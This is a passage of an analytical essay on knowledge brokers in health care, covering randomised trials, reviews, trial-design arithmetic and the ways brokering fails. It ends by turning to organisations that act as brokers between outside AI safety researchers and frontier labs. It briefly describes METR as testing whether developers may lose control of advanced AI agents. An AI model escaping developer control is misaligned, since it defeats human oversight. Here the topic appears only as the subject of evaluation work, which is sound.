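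### Why the broker arm did no better than the website arm

This result is odd because the broker arm also received the emails. If the broker had achieved nothing, her departments should have done about as well as the messages arm, which had the emails but no broker. Instead, they lost about half a programme on average, while the messages arm gained 1.4.

Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the broker's involvement was too brief and too light, since about 30% of the departments assigned to her hardly used her and many involved only one decision-maker. Too little involvement could explain why the broker added nothing to the emails, but not why the emails' benefit disappeared, because departments that ignored her still received the emails. Adjusting for low engagement also doesn't change the estimate much. If the whole difference between the broker and website arms came from the 70% of departments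 that took part fully, the effect in those departments would be −0.19 divided by 0.7, or −0.27 programmes.

Some of the researchers' other explanations fit better. The broker's many activities may have diluted a simple message about which programmes to run. Participants were also learning to find and judge research for themselves, which may have slowed their decisions. If so, the benefit might have come after the last interviews. The broker may also have prompted some departments to reconsider programmes they had recently chosen.

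The broker may also have changed how people answered the questions. One question was whether programmes focused on changing behaviour rather than gaining knowledge. A manager who had spent a year learning to read evaluations critically might answer no in 2006 after answering yes about the same programme in 2004. Nobody tested this, but it is a risk whenever an intervention teaches people to judge what they are reporting on.

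Chance probably played a part as well. The messages arm began with about one programme fewer than the other two, although the researchers had assigned departments at random. When a group starts low by chance, its next score tends to be closer to the average even if nothing has been done to help it. The trial's own estimates allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Scores varied between departments with a standard deviation of 1.38, and within the same department from one interview to the next with a standard deviation of 2.06. With two interviews at baseline, the share of a chance gap that one would expect to persist is:

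1.38² / (1.38² + 2.06²/2) ≈ 0.47

About half of the initial gap would therefore have closed by itself. Allowing for this reduces the messages' advantage over the website from 1.67 programmes to about 1.1, close to the smallest difference a trial of this size could distinguish from chance.

The scores were noisy partly because, in 30% of departments, a different person answered the questions at follow-up. Work on children's weight also spanned several divisions, so even a person who stayed might not have known about all of it. The evidence that emails beat a website is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figure. There is somewhat stronger evidence that this broker added little or nothing to the emails over this year, though the interval includes a gain of about one programme over the website alone.

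### Research culture

Before the trial, Dobbins and colleagues expected departments that placed little value on research to improve less than others. They tested this by comparing the effects predicted for departments that rated their research culture at 4 and at 6 on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.2.

At the lower rating, the website arm stayed the same, the messages arm improved a little and the broker arm improved most. At the higher rating, the messages arm improved a great deal, and the broker arm appeared to lose programmes. A plausible explanation is that a department already keen to use research mainly lacks time, so a short email about the right decision is enough. A less interested department may ignore the email and need someone to build its skills and support first.

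This hypothesis is worth testing, but it is not yet a sound basis for assigning brokers. The researchers could not randomly assign research culture, so departments that valued research may have differed in other ways, such as staffing. Research culture was also one of several characteristics they examined. Two others, how often people heard the term "research evidence" and whether supervisors expected them to use it, showed similar trends, but no characteristic stood out when the researchers analyzed several together. With 88 departments spread over three arms, each estimate for a low or high research culture is also based on few departments.

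### Physiotherapists brokering for their colleagues

A second Canadian study, *Using knowledge brokers to facilitate the uptake of pediatric measurement tools* (Russell, Rivard and colleagues, 2010), gave a much more favourable result. The researchers recruited 25 physiotherapists as brokers in 28 children's rehabilitation organisations to encourage colleagues to use four tools for measuring and understanding movement in children with cerebral palsy. The brokers attended a one-day workshop and had access to a private website with slides and summaries they could adapt. They could also ask questions of one another and of an experienced physiotherapist on the research team, whom the researchers called the "broker to the knowledge brokers".

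The researchers sent questionnaires to 122 physiotherapists before the brokers started, when the brokers finished at six months, and again at 12 and 18 months. The physiotherapists' self-reported knowledge of all four tools rose during the first six months, as did their reported use of three of them. These gains lasted to 18 months, although only 95 of the 122 responded by then.

The brokers achieved this in slightly less time than the outside broker had for each health department. Two hours a week for six months comes to 52 hours each, compared with about 57. But they worked in the same place as their colleagues, and each usually had between three and nine people to help and four specific tools to promote. A therapist could try one of the tools on the next child without anyone having to agree on a new policy or find a budget for a new programme.

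However, the study had no comparison group. The physiotherapists knew that their colleague was promoting the tools, and some may have reported using them more than they did. Therapists interested in measurement may have been more willing to join and to keep answering. The team's research centre had developed the tools, and therapists in Ontario had a long-standing partnership with it. A lasting rise for three of the four tools is still encouraging, but it would have been much more informative with a comparison group that received only the workshop materials.

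Bornbaum and colleagues looked for evidence of effectiveness in the 22 brokering projects they reviewed. Eight reported changes in knowledge, skills, policy or practice, but only the two Canadian studies met the reviewers' standard for rigour. One had positive results and the other did not, so the reviewers called the evidence inconclusive. Several of the other six studies reported results that would matter if brokering had caused them. For instance, three of six organisations developed policies for a healthy working environment after workshops on writing policy briefs. None of these six studies had a design that could show whether the changes would have happened anyway.

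"Inconclusive" is a fair description of the evidence, but the two rigorous studies do not carry equal weight. The physiotherapy study shows that reported practice improved while brokers were at work, and the randomised trial shows that departments with a broker did not improve more than departments with a website. Both results could be true if brokers had no effect, or if brokers help when they are colleagues promoting a simple tool but not when they are outsiders trying to influence policy. Research culture does not settle which explanation is right. Among the physiotherapists, a stronger culture predicted more use of only one of the four tools, while in the health departments the broker seemed to do better where the culture was weaker.

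### Weekend therapy in Australian and New Zealand hospitals

In *Effectiveness of knowledge brokering and recommendation dissemination for influencing healthcare resource allocation*, Sarkies, Robins and colleagues (2021) report a trial with a similar three-way comparison but a much better measure of what organisations did. The trial concerned allied health staff, such as physiotherapists, who mostly work from Monday to Friday. An earlier review had found that extra weekend services in rehabilitation units could shorten patients' stays by over two days, but the benefit on acute medical and surgical wards was less clear. Yet in Australia about 60% of acute wards had weekend physiotherapy, compared with about 30% of units for patients recovering after acute care.

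The researchers turned this into two recommendations. Hospitals should cut weekend work on general acute wards to at most 0.1% of all allied health service there, and raise it in rehabilitation units to between 10% and 20% for physiotherapy and occupational therapy. One group of hospitals received the recommendations by email. A second also had access to a broker with a doctorate and a background in allied health, who worked by webinar, telephone and email. A third continued as usual until the trial ended.

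To see whether anyone acted on the recommendations, the researchers compared a month of service records with the same month a year later. For three hospital groups, they had to use staffing ratios instead. The trial randomised the units that made staffing decisions, so a network that decided for several hospitals counted as one cluster. Otherwise, one manager might have received the broker's help for some hospitals and been expected to ignore it for the rest. The 45 clusters contained 132 hospitals and 833 wards.

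The researchers found no significant difference between the arms. Three clusters in the arm that received only the document went from following none of the recommendations to following at least one, but no clusters in the broker or usual-practice arms did.

The arms were not well matched at the start. Eight of the 14 clusters in the broker arm already followed one of the two recommendations, compared with one of 16 in the document arm and none of the 15 in the usual-practice arm. A likely reason is that five of the broker arm's clusters provided no weekend allied health, so their acute wards met the recommendation without anyone acting on it. This left fewer clusters in which a broker could make a difference. By mistake, one cluster in the document arm never received the document.

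The hospitals also made little use of the broker. The broker held 17 webinars, with 6 to 18 people at the first ones and 2 to 8 at the follow-ups, and only two clusters took part in more than two webinars. The most common reason managers gave for staying away was that they wanted to make the decision internally. Sarkies and colleagues therefore doubt that a second year would have helped, which is a reasonable answer to the argument that brokers only need more time.

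Mean length of stay fell by 0.55 days in the broker arm compared with usual practice (95% confidence interval −1.16 to 0.06), and the fall was statistically significant in one further analysis. It would be unwise to credit the broker with this, because length-of-stay data were missing for most wards and there is no obvious way the broker could have shortened stays when weekend services had not moved towards the recommendations.

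### Why 833 wards were too few

A trial with 833 wards sounds large. But two wards under the same manager tend to have similar weekend services, so the second adds less information than a ward from somewhere else would. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if wards in the same cluster are no more alike than any other wards, and 1 if they are identical. The design effect is the factor by which the similarity inflates the number of wards a trial needs:

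design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of wards per cluster and ρ is the intracluster correlation. With 833 wards in 45 clusters, m is about 18.5. Assuming a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 17.5 × 0.3, or 6.25. Dividing 833 by 6.25 shows that the trial had roughly as much information as 133 unrelated wards, or 44 in each arm. Sarkies and colleagues could not estimate the correlation in advance, but they later estimated it at 0.31 for following the recommendations, which would make the equivalent number of unrelated wards 130. The true number is probably lower because the clusters varied in size.

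Adding more wards from the same hospitals would hardly have helped. However many wards each cluster had, the effective number of wards could not exceed the number of clusters divided by the correlation, or about 145 (45 divided by 0.31). The researchers had planned for 25 clusters in each arm, which would have given at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 50% in the share of clusters that fully followed the recommendations. They had 14 to 16 per arm, and no cluster fully followed the recommendations at any point.

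Comparing whole clusters gave no usable estimate of the broker's effect: the result was 1.24 on a logarithmic scale, with a confidence interval from about −7,000 to 7,000. No cluster in the usual-practice arm had followed either recommendation, before or after, so the statistical model could not calculate a ratio.

The comparison of wards is more informative. The odds that a ward followed its recommendation were 0.89 times as high with a broker as with usual practice, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.35. This result is compatible with a modest benefit or harm, but a dramatic improvement seems unlikely. Missing data and the uneven start make even this uncertain. The trial gives no sign that the broker helped, but it could easily have missed a useful but moderate effect.

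Sarkies and colleagues also cite a trial by Minian and colleagues, published the same year, in clinics that ran a stop-smoking programme. A remote broker was no better than generic emails at getting staff to give patients resources for managing their mood. In three randomised trials, then, a broker working from outside did no better than emails or a document. Limited contact between the broker and the people making decisions may have weakened the results in all three, but most organisations that share a broker can expect similarly limited contact.

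### The EMBRACE trial

The pharmacists in EMBRACE had more contact with the people they were helping, as they worked on site in 19 Australian care homes. According to Australian Pharmacist (2024), seven pharmacists trained as brokers for the trial, which began in October 2023 and ran for 12 months. It compared three ways of getting staff to follow the guideline on psychotropic drugs, each of which included the one before it:

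1. distributing the guideline and related materials;
2. adding education for staff, led by a pharmacist;
3. adding a broker to draw up and lead a local action plan.

With 19 homes, assigning each one to a single strategy would have left about six in each arm. The researchers instead used a helix-counterbalanced design, in which every home receives all three strategies at the same time, each for a different problem. As Bell and colleagues explain, the problems in this case were three classes of drug: antidepressants, benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) and antipsychotics. The researchers divided the homes into three groups and rotated the pairings:

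| Group of homes | Guideline only | Education | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | Antidepressants | Benzodiazepines | Antipsychotics |
| Another group | Benzodiazepines | Antipsychotics | Antidepressants |
| The remaining group | Antipsychotics | Antidepressants | Benzodiazepines |

The design pairs each strategy with each class of drug once, so if antipsychotics are harder to reduce than antidepressants, this affects all three strategies equally. A particularly good manager at one home also affects all three. The trial can therefore compare strategies within homes as well as between them, which requires fewer homes for the same precision. Every home also gets some help from a broker, which makes it easier to recruit homes that would resent being in a control group.

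The drawback is that a strategy aimed at one class of drug can spill over to another. If a broker persuades a home to review every resident's antipsychotics after 12 weeks, the nurses may also start asking when the doctor last reviewed the benzodiazepines, which in that home are assigned to the education strategy. The more the broker changes general habits, the more the results of the other two strategies will improve, and the smaller her advantage over them will appear. This matters especially in EMBRACE, where the same doctors and nurses handle all three classes under one guideline.

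Ea, Bell and colleagues report in *Turning evidence-into-action* that departures from the guideline became less common under all three strategies, with no significant difference between them. Using brokers was therefore not demonstrably better than distributing the guideline. A sample of 19 homes could easily be too small to reveal a moderate difference, so the result does not show that the strategies were equally good.

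The improvement over time is also hard to interpret, because the trial had no comparison group without the guideline. Care homes were changing in other ways. In July 2024, nine months into the trial, Australia began a national programme to place pharmacists in aged care, which may have drawn attention to medicines in all the homes.

Monash University's press release gives a more favourable impression of the trial than the results do. *Systems-level approaches crucial to translating research into aged care practice* announces the trial's publication in *Implementation Science* and credits "strategic, systems-level approaches" with significantly improving how staff follow guidelines. It describes the trial as using several approaches "rather than simply distributing a manual and hoping for the best". But distributing the guideline was one of the three strategies, and staff followed the guideline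 better under that strategy too. The press release does not mention that the broker showed no significant advantage over distributing the guideline. Its claims of improvement may be accurate, but a care provider deciding whether to pay for a broker needs to know about that comparison.

Ea and colleagues' interviews with 34 staff suggest ways to improve each strategy. One-page fact sheets seemed most useful for reinforcing what staff had learned in training, and training seemed to work best when it was short, frequent and held one-on-one or in small groups. These are staff members' impressions, which the trial did not test separately.

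*Tailored interventions for inappropriate psychotropic drug use in nursing home residents* (2025) reports another recent trial in nursing homes, which had the untreated comparison that EMBRACE lacked. Researchers assigned homes either to start the intervention straight away or to carry on as usual for eight months. The intervention combined tailored information, outside coaching and participatory action research, in which staff help to study and change their own practice. Brokers do much of this work, although here the homes received it as a package. After eight months, the researchers found no effect on an index of inappropriate prescribing, with a difference of 0.56 points and an interval from −2.45 to 3.58.

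In the MEGA-MAC trial of paired brokers in care homes, Cross and colleagues plan to measure practice three times before the brokers start and three times afterwards. Repeated measurement before the start can show whether homes were already improving, which a single baseline cannot. But the trial has no comparison homes, so it will be difficult to rule out the effect of another national change at the same time.

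### Reviews of brokers and guidelines

In *Roles and effectiveness of knowledge brokers for translating clinical practice guidelines*, Cross, Haines and colleagues (2023) used the two-role definition of a broker to gather a larger set of studies on getting health professionals to follow a guideline. They found 16 published since 2014. Ten reported better adherence, two had mixed results and four found no significant change.

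Seven of the ten non-randomised studies were positive, compared with three of the six randomised trials. Only one of the non-randomised studies had a control group, and its results were mixed, with adherence rising at one site but not at another, which had lost its broker. All seven positive non-randomised studies therefore lacked a control group. Two of them also had serious gaps in completion. In one, only 28 of 45 brokers completed every part of the intervention, and in the other, only 14 of 75 nurses completed all the assessments.

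The six randomised trials were as follows. An odds ratio above 1 means that the result was more common with the broker.

| What the guideline covered | Who did the brokering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening after a head injury | Local opinion leaders | Odds ratio for appropriate screening 20.1 (6.8 to 59.3) |
| Care in pregnancy | Midwives acting as opinion leaders | Odds ratio for patients reporting the recommended care 2.32 (1.94 to 2.76) |
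| Hand hygiene | Change agents chosen by peers or by managers | Both groups improved; no significant difference between them |
| Stroke care in emergency departments | Opinion leaders and champions | No significant difference on any of 23 measures |
| Cancer pain | Champions | Odds ratio for reduced pain 1.12 (0.79 to 1.60) |
| Starting dialysis early | An outside "knowledge translation broker" | 2.6 percentage points fewer patients (11.7 fewer to 6.5 more) |

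The review counts the hand hygiene trial as a success, but the trial compared brokers chosen by peers with brokers chosen by managers. It found that peers and managers chose about equally well, but it can't show whether hand hygiene would have improved without a broker. Of the five trials that did test the effect of having a broker, two were positive.

Those two trials are a reason for optimism, particularly the head injury trial, which was at low risk of most kinds of bias. Its odds ratio of 20 could reflect a rise from 1% to 17% of patients receiving the recommended care, because odds ratios can be huge when hardly anyone followed the recommendation before. The cancer pain trial might have missed an effect on practice, since the figure in the table is for patients' pain, and staff could have followed the guideline more closely without patients feeling better.

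Most of the 16 studies combined the broker with other measures, and members of the research team sometimes wrote or distributed the materials themselves. Cross and colleagues could not separate the broker's contribution from the rest. When they compared the activities in successful and unsuccessful studies, they found positive results in six of the seven studies that used audit and feedback, ten of the 13 that educated staff, and only one of the three that kept exploring barriers to lasting change. They saw no clear pattern, and the counts are too small and the studies too different to show which activities work.

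The studies in the review used many different names for the people doing the brokering, which allows a crude comparison between brokers and similar roles. Of the seven studies with local opinion leaders, five were positive. Both studies of academic detailers were positive, though neither had a control group. Of the four with champions, one was positive. Only two studies called the person a broker, and neither was clearly positive. One had mixed results and the other was the dialysis trial. Everyone in the review did at least two of a broker's roles, so these results don't show that opinion leaders work and brokers don't. But they are a reason not to treat the review's ten positive studies as evidence for hiring someone from outside with the title of knowledge broker. In 13 of the 16 studies, the people doing the brokering already belonged to the organisation.

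Only the head injury and pregnancy trials examined value for money, and neither found that the intervention was cost-effective. These were also the two trials in which a randomised comparison had shown a benefit. An intervention can change practice and still cost more than the change is worth, so a funder would need cost figures even after a positive trial.

### How to test a broker fairly

The comparison group should get something cheap that an employer would otherwise use. In the Canadian trial, the messages and broker arms had the same reviews and emails, so the difference between their results isolates what the broker added. Comparing a broker with nothing would mix her contribution with the effect of the emails. A stricter test would give the comparison organisations the money a broker would cost, to spend on improving the same practice however they liked. Some might hire another nurse,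 and it would be useful to know whether that worked better.

Researchers should then measure behaviour without relying on reports from the people the broker has been helping. The trial of weekend therapy did this well by using hospital service records. Researchers could use pharmacy records to measure prescribing, and budgets and school visits to check whether a health department's programmes are running. Whoever collects the data should not know which organisations had a broker. Records also make staff turnover less of a problem, because a roster still shows last year's decisions after a manager has left.

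The number of clusters matters more than the number of wards or patients. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of wards following a guideline. If the wards were unrelated, they would need about 385 in each arm. The cluster size and correlation from the weekend therapy trial give a design effect of about 6.4, which raises the requirement to nearly 2,500 wards per arm, in about 133 clusters. That trial had 45 clusters in total. If the correlation were only 0.05, about 39 clusters per arm would be enough. Adjusting for each ward's starting performance would reduce these numbers, but estimating the correlation from existing records first would still help researchers decide whether a trial is feasible.

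A counterbalanced design can reduce the number of organisations needed if the problems are different enough to limit spillover. There would probably be less spillover between wound care and vaccination than between two types of sedative. To test the finding about research culture, researchers should measure culture first, then randomise separately among organisations with strong and weak cultures, with enough of each to compare.

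Follow-up should last long enough for the organisation to make the decision being studied. A health department that sets its programmes once a year might spend the first year learning to find evidence, use it in the second year's plan and deliver the new programme in the third. Measuring at the end of each year would show whether the broker was slow or ineffective. Recording how often people used the broker would also help, but the analysis should still count every organisation in its assigned arm. Dropping those that ignored her would leave the most motivated organisations in the broker arm and make her look more effective than she was.

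Dobbins and colleagues came to doubt whether randomised trials suit this kind of work, partly because the trial arms still differed in ways they could not remove. They recommended adding case studies, qualitative research and repeated measurement over time to find out when and why brokers help. Sarkies and colleagues reply that money spent on brokers could otherwise go to treatments that are known to work, so somebody has to establish whether brokers are effective. Their argument is stronger, because differences between arms mostly result from having few organisations, and a case study of a single organisation has the same problem in a worse form. Interviews are still needed to learn, for example, why managers stayed away from the webinars.

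An employer with one hospital cannot run a large trial but can still avoid the most common mistakes. It could choose two guidelines that staff often fail to follow, send out a one-page summary of each, and toss a coin to decide which one the broker will work on. Someone other than the broker would audit how well staff follow both guidelines for six months beforehand and a year or two afterwards. If practice improved equally on both, the hospital would have reason to doubt that the broker was responsible. The result from one hospital would be weak evidence, but several hospitals could do the same thing and pool their audits as a first step towards a proper trial.

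## How brokering fails and how to notice

A trial can show that a broker made no difference, but not always why. Researchers who have watched brokers at work describe several recurring problems, and a manager could notice most of them within months.

Kislov, Wilson and Boaden (2017), in *The 'dark side' of knowledge brokering*, collected many of these problems in health care. They drew on recent studies and their own experience, without a formal literature review, so their essay shows how brokering can fail but not how often. They describe three sources of tension. Finding and packaging information is easier to complete and count than building skills, so it can displace the rest of the job. Guidelines, clinical experience and knowledge of local routines can conflict. A person who works between two groups may belong to neither.

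The most detailed case comes from England. *Understanding knowledge brokerage and its transformative potential* (Chew, Armstrong and Martin, 2021) followed seven brokers for four years in a partnership between a university and National Health Service (NHS) organisations. The partnership received £20 million over five years so that researchers and health staff would plan and use research together. One researcher spent about 250 hours observing the brokers and the partnership's meetings, and the team also read the brokers' diaries, ran two focus groups with them and conducted 31 interviews. *Institutionalising knowledge brokering as a sustainable knowledge translation solution in healthcare* (Chew, Armstrong and Martin, 2013), from the same evaluation, concluded that professional boundaries, organisational norms and the lack of a career path made it difficult to sustain such full-time posts,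 though better support might help.

### A junior post with a large task

The partnership expected its brokers to change how researchers and hospitals worked together, but it graded the posts at the level of a newly qualified midwife or pharmacist. Most brokers were recent graduates with little experience of hospitals or research. They had no budget. Some learned from meeting minutes that others had discussed their work without them. One had an office in a nearly empty former asylum and could not move until the personnel department decided where the post belonged.

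Chew and colleagues explain the brokers' weakness with ideas from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. People gain influence in a field through resources that others in it value, which Bourdieu calls economic, cultural and social capital (roughly, money, expertise and contacts). Researchers value a doctorate highly, while hospital staff place more value on clinical experience and knowing the budget holders. The brokers had little of any of these, and neutrality alone gave nobody a reason to listen to them. Martin, Chew and Armstrong (2021), in *Stateless nomads, with little to trade*, conclude that a broker needs enough of what each side values to avoid being pushed aside.

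The posts also offered poor career prospects. Research Impact Canada's *Sustainability and Institutionalization of Knowledge Brokers* compares the 2013 paper with Lightowler and Knight's interviews with 16 brokers at the University of Edinburgh. Brokers in both places had limited-term contracts, few training opportunities and no route to promotion. Research Impact Canada is unsympathetic to complaints about the variety of tasks, since staff in university technology transfer offices also do many different things, and blames poor management instead. This is partly fair, because the English brokers had job descriptions of up to ten pages that set no clear priorities, which a good manager could have fixed. But a line manager could not have raised the brokers' grade or found a budget without approval from more senior staff.

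An employer can avoid much of this by hiring someone both sides respect, limiting the job to a few tasks, and giving the broker a small budget and access to the relevant meetings. The broker will still need support from managers. According to Monash University, a companion study to the EMBRACE trial found that brokers' success in care homes depended heavily on the homes' leadership and culture and on dedicated support. More training is unlikely to help a broker whose managers regularly leave her out of meetings about her own projects.

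### Answering to two employers

NHS organisations employed the English brokers, but the partnership's central staff helped manage them. One broker complained that what the partnership wanted "changes every day". The partnership's main funder judged it largely by publications, completed doctorates and further grants, which were of little use to a hospital manager trying to improve a service. A broker in this position can do work that satisfies one organisation but disappoints the other.

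A quick check is to ask each manager separately for the broker's three main tasks this quarter. If the lists differ, the managers should agree on the tasks between themselves, because the broker is usually junior to both. It helps if both managers sign a single work plan and name one person to decide when urgent requests clash. Dividing the broker's week in half is not enough if each employer still expects full-time output.

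### Drifting to one side

Some of the English brokers gradually came to work mainly on the hospital side, where they knew people and could offer research skills that colleagues lacked. One helped a doctor with a statistical analysis. This work was useful but did little to change what the university studied. The academics who led the partnership had come to think that change was needed in the health service, and one research lead dismissed the broker as "almost like a PR person".

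Taking a side can be a sensible way for a broker to cope. Kislov, Hodgson and Boaden (2016), in *Professionals as knowledge brokers*, note that the brokers in the 2013 paper also coped by supporting one another and using the vagueness of the role to shape it themselves. But a broker who depends on one side for her office, her allies and her next contract may start leaving out findings that side dislikes. In a poster with the same title as the 2017 essay, Kislov warns that brokers are too easily influenced by the more powerful party.

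A care home's broker might find a review showing that the manager's favourite training programme does not prevent falls, just as the manager is deciding whether to renew the broker's contract. The broker could leave the finding out without lying, by deciding that the homes in the review were too different from hers. Chew and colleagues document drift but not this kind of filtering, which is hard to study because an omitted finding leaves no trace.

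The remedy is a log in which the broker records each search, what it turned up, what she passed on and why she left out the rest. Once a quarter, a librarian or another broker can repeat one of the searches and compare the results. The log should also include messages from practitioners to researchers, such as nurses' complaints that a recommendation is unworkable, because a broker close to the researchers may be tempted to drop them.

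### Bottlenecks

Appointing a broker can make the flow of knowledge depend on one person's contacts, preferences and skills. People who used to phone researchers themselves may wait for the broker to do it. Brokers' workloads can also grow unnoticed. In its third year, the Ontario seniors' network had six brokers for 13 communities of practice (an average of 2.2 communities each), and a year later it had five for 19 (3.8 each). Conklin and colleagues do not report that this caused delays, and the established communities needed less help than new ones, but a manager who sees a jump of that size should check for delays.

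Delays can lengthen suddenly as a broker approaches her limit. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from request to answer is:

average time = 1 / (requests she can handle per month − requests she receives per month)

If a broker can handle ten requests a month and receives eight, people wait half a month on average. With nine requests they wait a month, and with 9.5 they wait two. So she may already be a bottleneck even though she answers nearly as many requests as ever. The age of the oldest unanswered request is a better warning sign than the number of requests she answers. She can shorten the queue by reusing earlier answers, turning down low-priority topics and introducing people who can deal with each other directly.

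### Colleagues who leave it to the broker

A broker can also be so helpful that nobody else learns anything. Kislov and colleagues (2016) studied this in a British partnership that seconded clinicians part-time to help general practices follow guidelines. The study covered three projects and 57 participants, and drew mainly on interviews, with 14 hours of observation. The seconded clinicians had little authority over the practices. They relied on others to help them reach staff, fitted in with the practices' existing habits, and moved from helping others do the work to doing it themselves.

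In an example from the 2017 essay, specialist nurses working as brokers found it much easier to audit general practices' registers of patients with chronic diseases than to get clinicians to change their practice in response. The project met its formal targets, but Kislov and colleagues question how much the clinicians learned and whether the improvement would last. The nurses' expertise contributed to the problem, because it made doing the audit quicker than teaching it.

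Something similar could happen with reading research. A doctor who receives a good summary every month has less reason to open the original trials. Neither the essay nor the 2016 study measured whether clinicians read less after a broker arrived, so this remains a plausible risk. Some dependence is fine, as when hospitals rely on pharmacists to check doses. Dependence on a broker becomes a problem when nobody else can tell that a summary is wrong. A manager can test for this by occasionally asking staff to appraise a new paper before the broker comments on it. If none of them can, the broker should spend less time writing summaries and more time appraising papers with colleagues.

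### Evidence for a decision already taken

A manager who has already chosen a programme may ask the broker for studies to put in the budget request. The broker, glad to help, finds some and records another case of research informing a decision. This is strategic use, but it can easily look like uptake. In the trial of weekend therapy, for example, a hospital that already followed a recommendation could have cited it to defend its existing roster without changing anything.

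The wording of a request can suggest that the decision has already been made. "Find evidence for the new clinic" is more suspicious than "Does this kind of clinic work?" Before searching, the broker can ask what result would change the plan. If the answer is "nothing", she can still supply the evidence, including studies that count against the plan, but she should not record it as uptake. If she refuses altogether, decision-makers might not listen to her next time, and the plan may be a good one anyway.

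Checking dates helps to distinguish this problem from simple lateness. In Bristol, researchers and local health commissioners, the officials who decide which services to buy, spent two years evaluating a £1.4 million telehealth service. The commissioners had needed the report 18 months earlier, and it made little difference to their decisions. They had wanted an answer, so the remedy was a quicker, rougher evaluation rather than a more sceptical broker.

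### When the broker leaves or the money stops

Brokers often have good reason to leave. Kislov and colleagues note in their 2017 essay that clinicians, managers and researchers may return to traditional jobs that offer more credibility and security, taking what they learned with them. A successor can use a broker's contact list to find the right people, but can't learn from it why they responded to the broker.

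The contact on the other side can leave too. One researcher on secondment to the Bristol commissioners worked well with a senior commissioner for about six months, until that person moved to another project. Four people then held the lead role in turn, and the researcher never built a comparable partnership with any of them. Every important relationship should therefore involve at least two people on each side. When a broker resigns, a few weeks of overlap with her successor are probably more useful than a long handover document.

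When a project grant funds a broker, the host organisation can use the broker's help without ever deciding whether it would pay for it. The broker predictably leaves when the grant ends, and old habits may return. A broker interviewed for *A mixed methods examination of knowledge brokers* (Newman, DeForge and colleagues, 2020) described projects in which nobody had put anything formal in place, so that afterwards "it all just goes back to the way it was before".

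One way to avoid this is to have the host pay a growing share of the salary each year and decide on permanent funding at least a year before the grant runs out. A host that won't pay even a quarter may not value the broker much. Another way is to add brokering to an existing permanent job, which Kislov and colleagues suggest as an alternative to full-time posts. But Lightowler and Knight found that combining brokering with other functions left less time for it, so a combined post needs protected hours.

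### How brokers judge their own work

Many of these failures can go unnoticed because brokers do not measure uptake. Newman and colleagues interviewed eight Canadian brokers and analysed questionnaires from another 56 in 2014 and 2015. Half of the questionnaire respondents usually or always evaluated the effect of their work, 23% sometimes did, and 23% rarely or never did. The sample was small and relied partly on brokers passing the invitation to colleagues, so these percentages are rough.

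Most respondents said that the best evidence of success was research being used in decisions, but they most commonly measured the use of their products, such as website visits and downloads. Some interviewees looked for changes in policy and assumed that brokering had helped to cause them. Others relied on client satisfaction, and one half-seriously suggested repeat business as the measure. Repeat business is a risky measure because a broker who tells clients only what they want to hear may get plenty of it.

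The brokers mostly borrowed general frameworks rather than ones specific to brokering, most often the Knowledge-to-Action framework and PARIHS. One interviewee used Knowledge-to-Action to explain to clients which part of a project they were working on, and others liked PARIHS because it was simple and concrete. Some combined the two, using one to plan the steps and the other to look for local obstacles. Brokers could have used either as a reminder to evaluate, but Newman and colleagues suspect that they neglect evaluation when clients don't ask for it. An employer can ask for evaluation at the start and pay someone else to do it.

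### Would a team do better?

Kislov and colleagues propose moving from individual brokers to shared brokering by teams, with support from the whole organisation. They argue mainly that hardly anyone has all the necessary knowledge and standing. Clinicians are credible but may lack management skills, and nurses can struggle to influence doctors. Managers may find it hard to appraise evidence. Researchers have an interest in promoting research and may underestimate the complications of clinical care. Someone who knows only the literature would also miss what Gabbay and le May call "mindlines", the unwritten rules that doctors form through experience and conversations with colleagues, and rely on more than written guidelines.

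The Bristol secondments show how a team can work. Between 2013 and 2016, four commissioners spent part of each week in a university research unit, and two researchers did the same in a commissioning organisation. A manager who knew both research and commissioning brought them together every two weeks. When two academics wanted help with a mental health grant application, a researcher on the team explained why commissioners' input mattered, and a commissioner on the team translated the jargon and prepared the right officials for the meeting. The application succeeded, and three commissioners joined the project. Team members also had colleagues they could tell when they felt lost.

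This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether teams work better than individuals. The team cost £150,000 a year and worked with stable, solvent organisations whose leaders already knew each other. Its members did some of the evaluation themselves. The clearest effects were on the brokers and their immediate colleagues, and the brokers still had too many people giving them tasks and few career options afterwards.

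The broader version of the proposal makes everyone responsible for brokering, and the serious risk is that nobody does it. A nurse may assume that the librarian has checked for new evidence, while the librarian waits for a question. Conklin and colleagues likewise suggest that brokering may come to be seen as a set of skills for policy makers, caregivers and researchers. Spreading the skills is sensible, but even if brokering is in many people's job descriptions, it's possible that none of them will set aside time for it.

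The objection is weaker against a small team with a leader, as in Bristol. Such a team can make one person responsible for each question or partner organisation and have another cover absences. That removes the single point of failure while keeping responsibility clear. An organisation that can afford only one broker could reasonably compromise by giving her a deputy with a few protected hours a week and a senior sponsor who can get her into meetings.

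### Signs to check each quarter

Each of these signs is a reason to ask the broker and the people she works with what is happening, though none proves that brokering has failed.

| Problem | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| No authority or career path | Invitations to meetings, and what follows the current contract | Others discuss her projects without her, or nobody can name a next post |
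| Divided loyalty | Each manager's list of her three main tasks | The lists differ and nobody has settled which comes first |
| Bottleneck | The age of the oldest unanswered request | The wait is longer than last quarter |
| Dependence | A staff member's appraisal of a new paper | Nobody can do it without her |
| Drift and filtering | Her search log, with one search repeated by someone else | Unwelcome findings are missing, or all her messages go one way |
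| Decisions already taken | The dates and wording of requests | Most requests come after the decision or ask only for support |
| Loss of relationships | The number of contacts who know a second person on her side | Important contacts know only her |
| Funding that ends | The end date and the host's written plans | Less than a year remains and nobody has agreed to pay |
| Diffuse responsibility in a team | The name beside each open question | There is no name, or there are several |

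## Liaison between outside safety researchers and frontier labs

Several organisations already carry information in and out of frontier labs, mostly to test the labs' models. They count as successful knowledge brokers if they do at least two of a broker's three jobs (managing knowledge, linking people and building skills) and a lab then uses the knowledge they bring.

### Who does a broker's work

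METR is an American non-profit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It says its purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced agents. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. Since then it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a large amount of free access to their models. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

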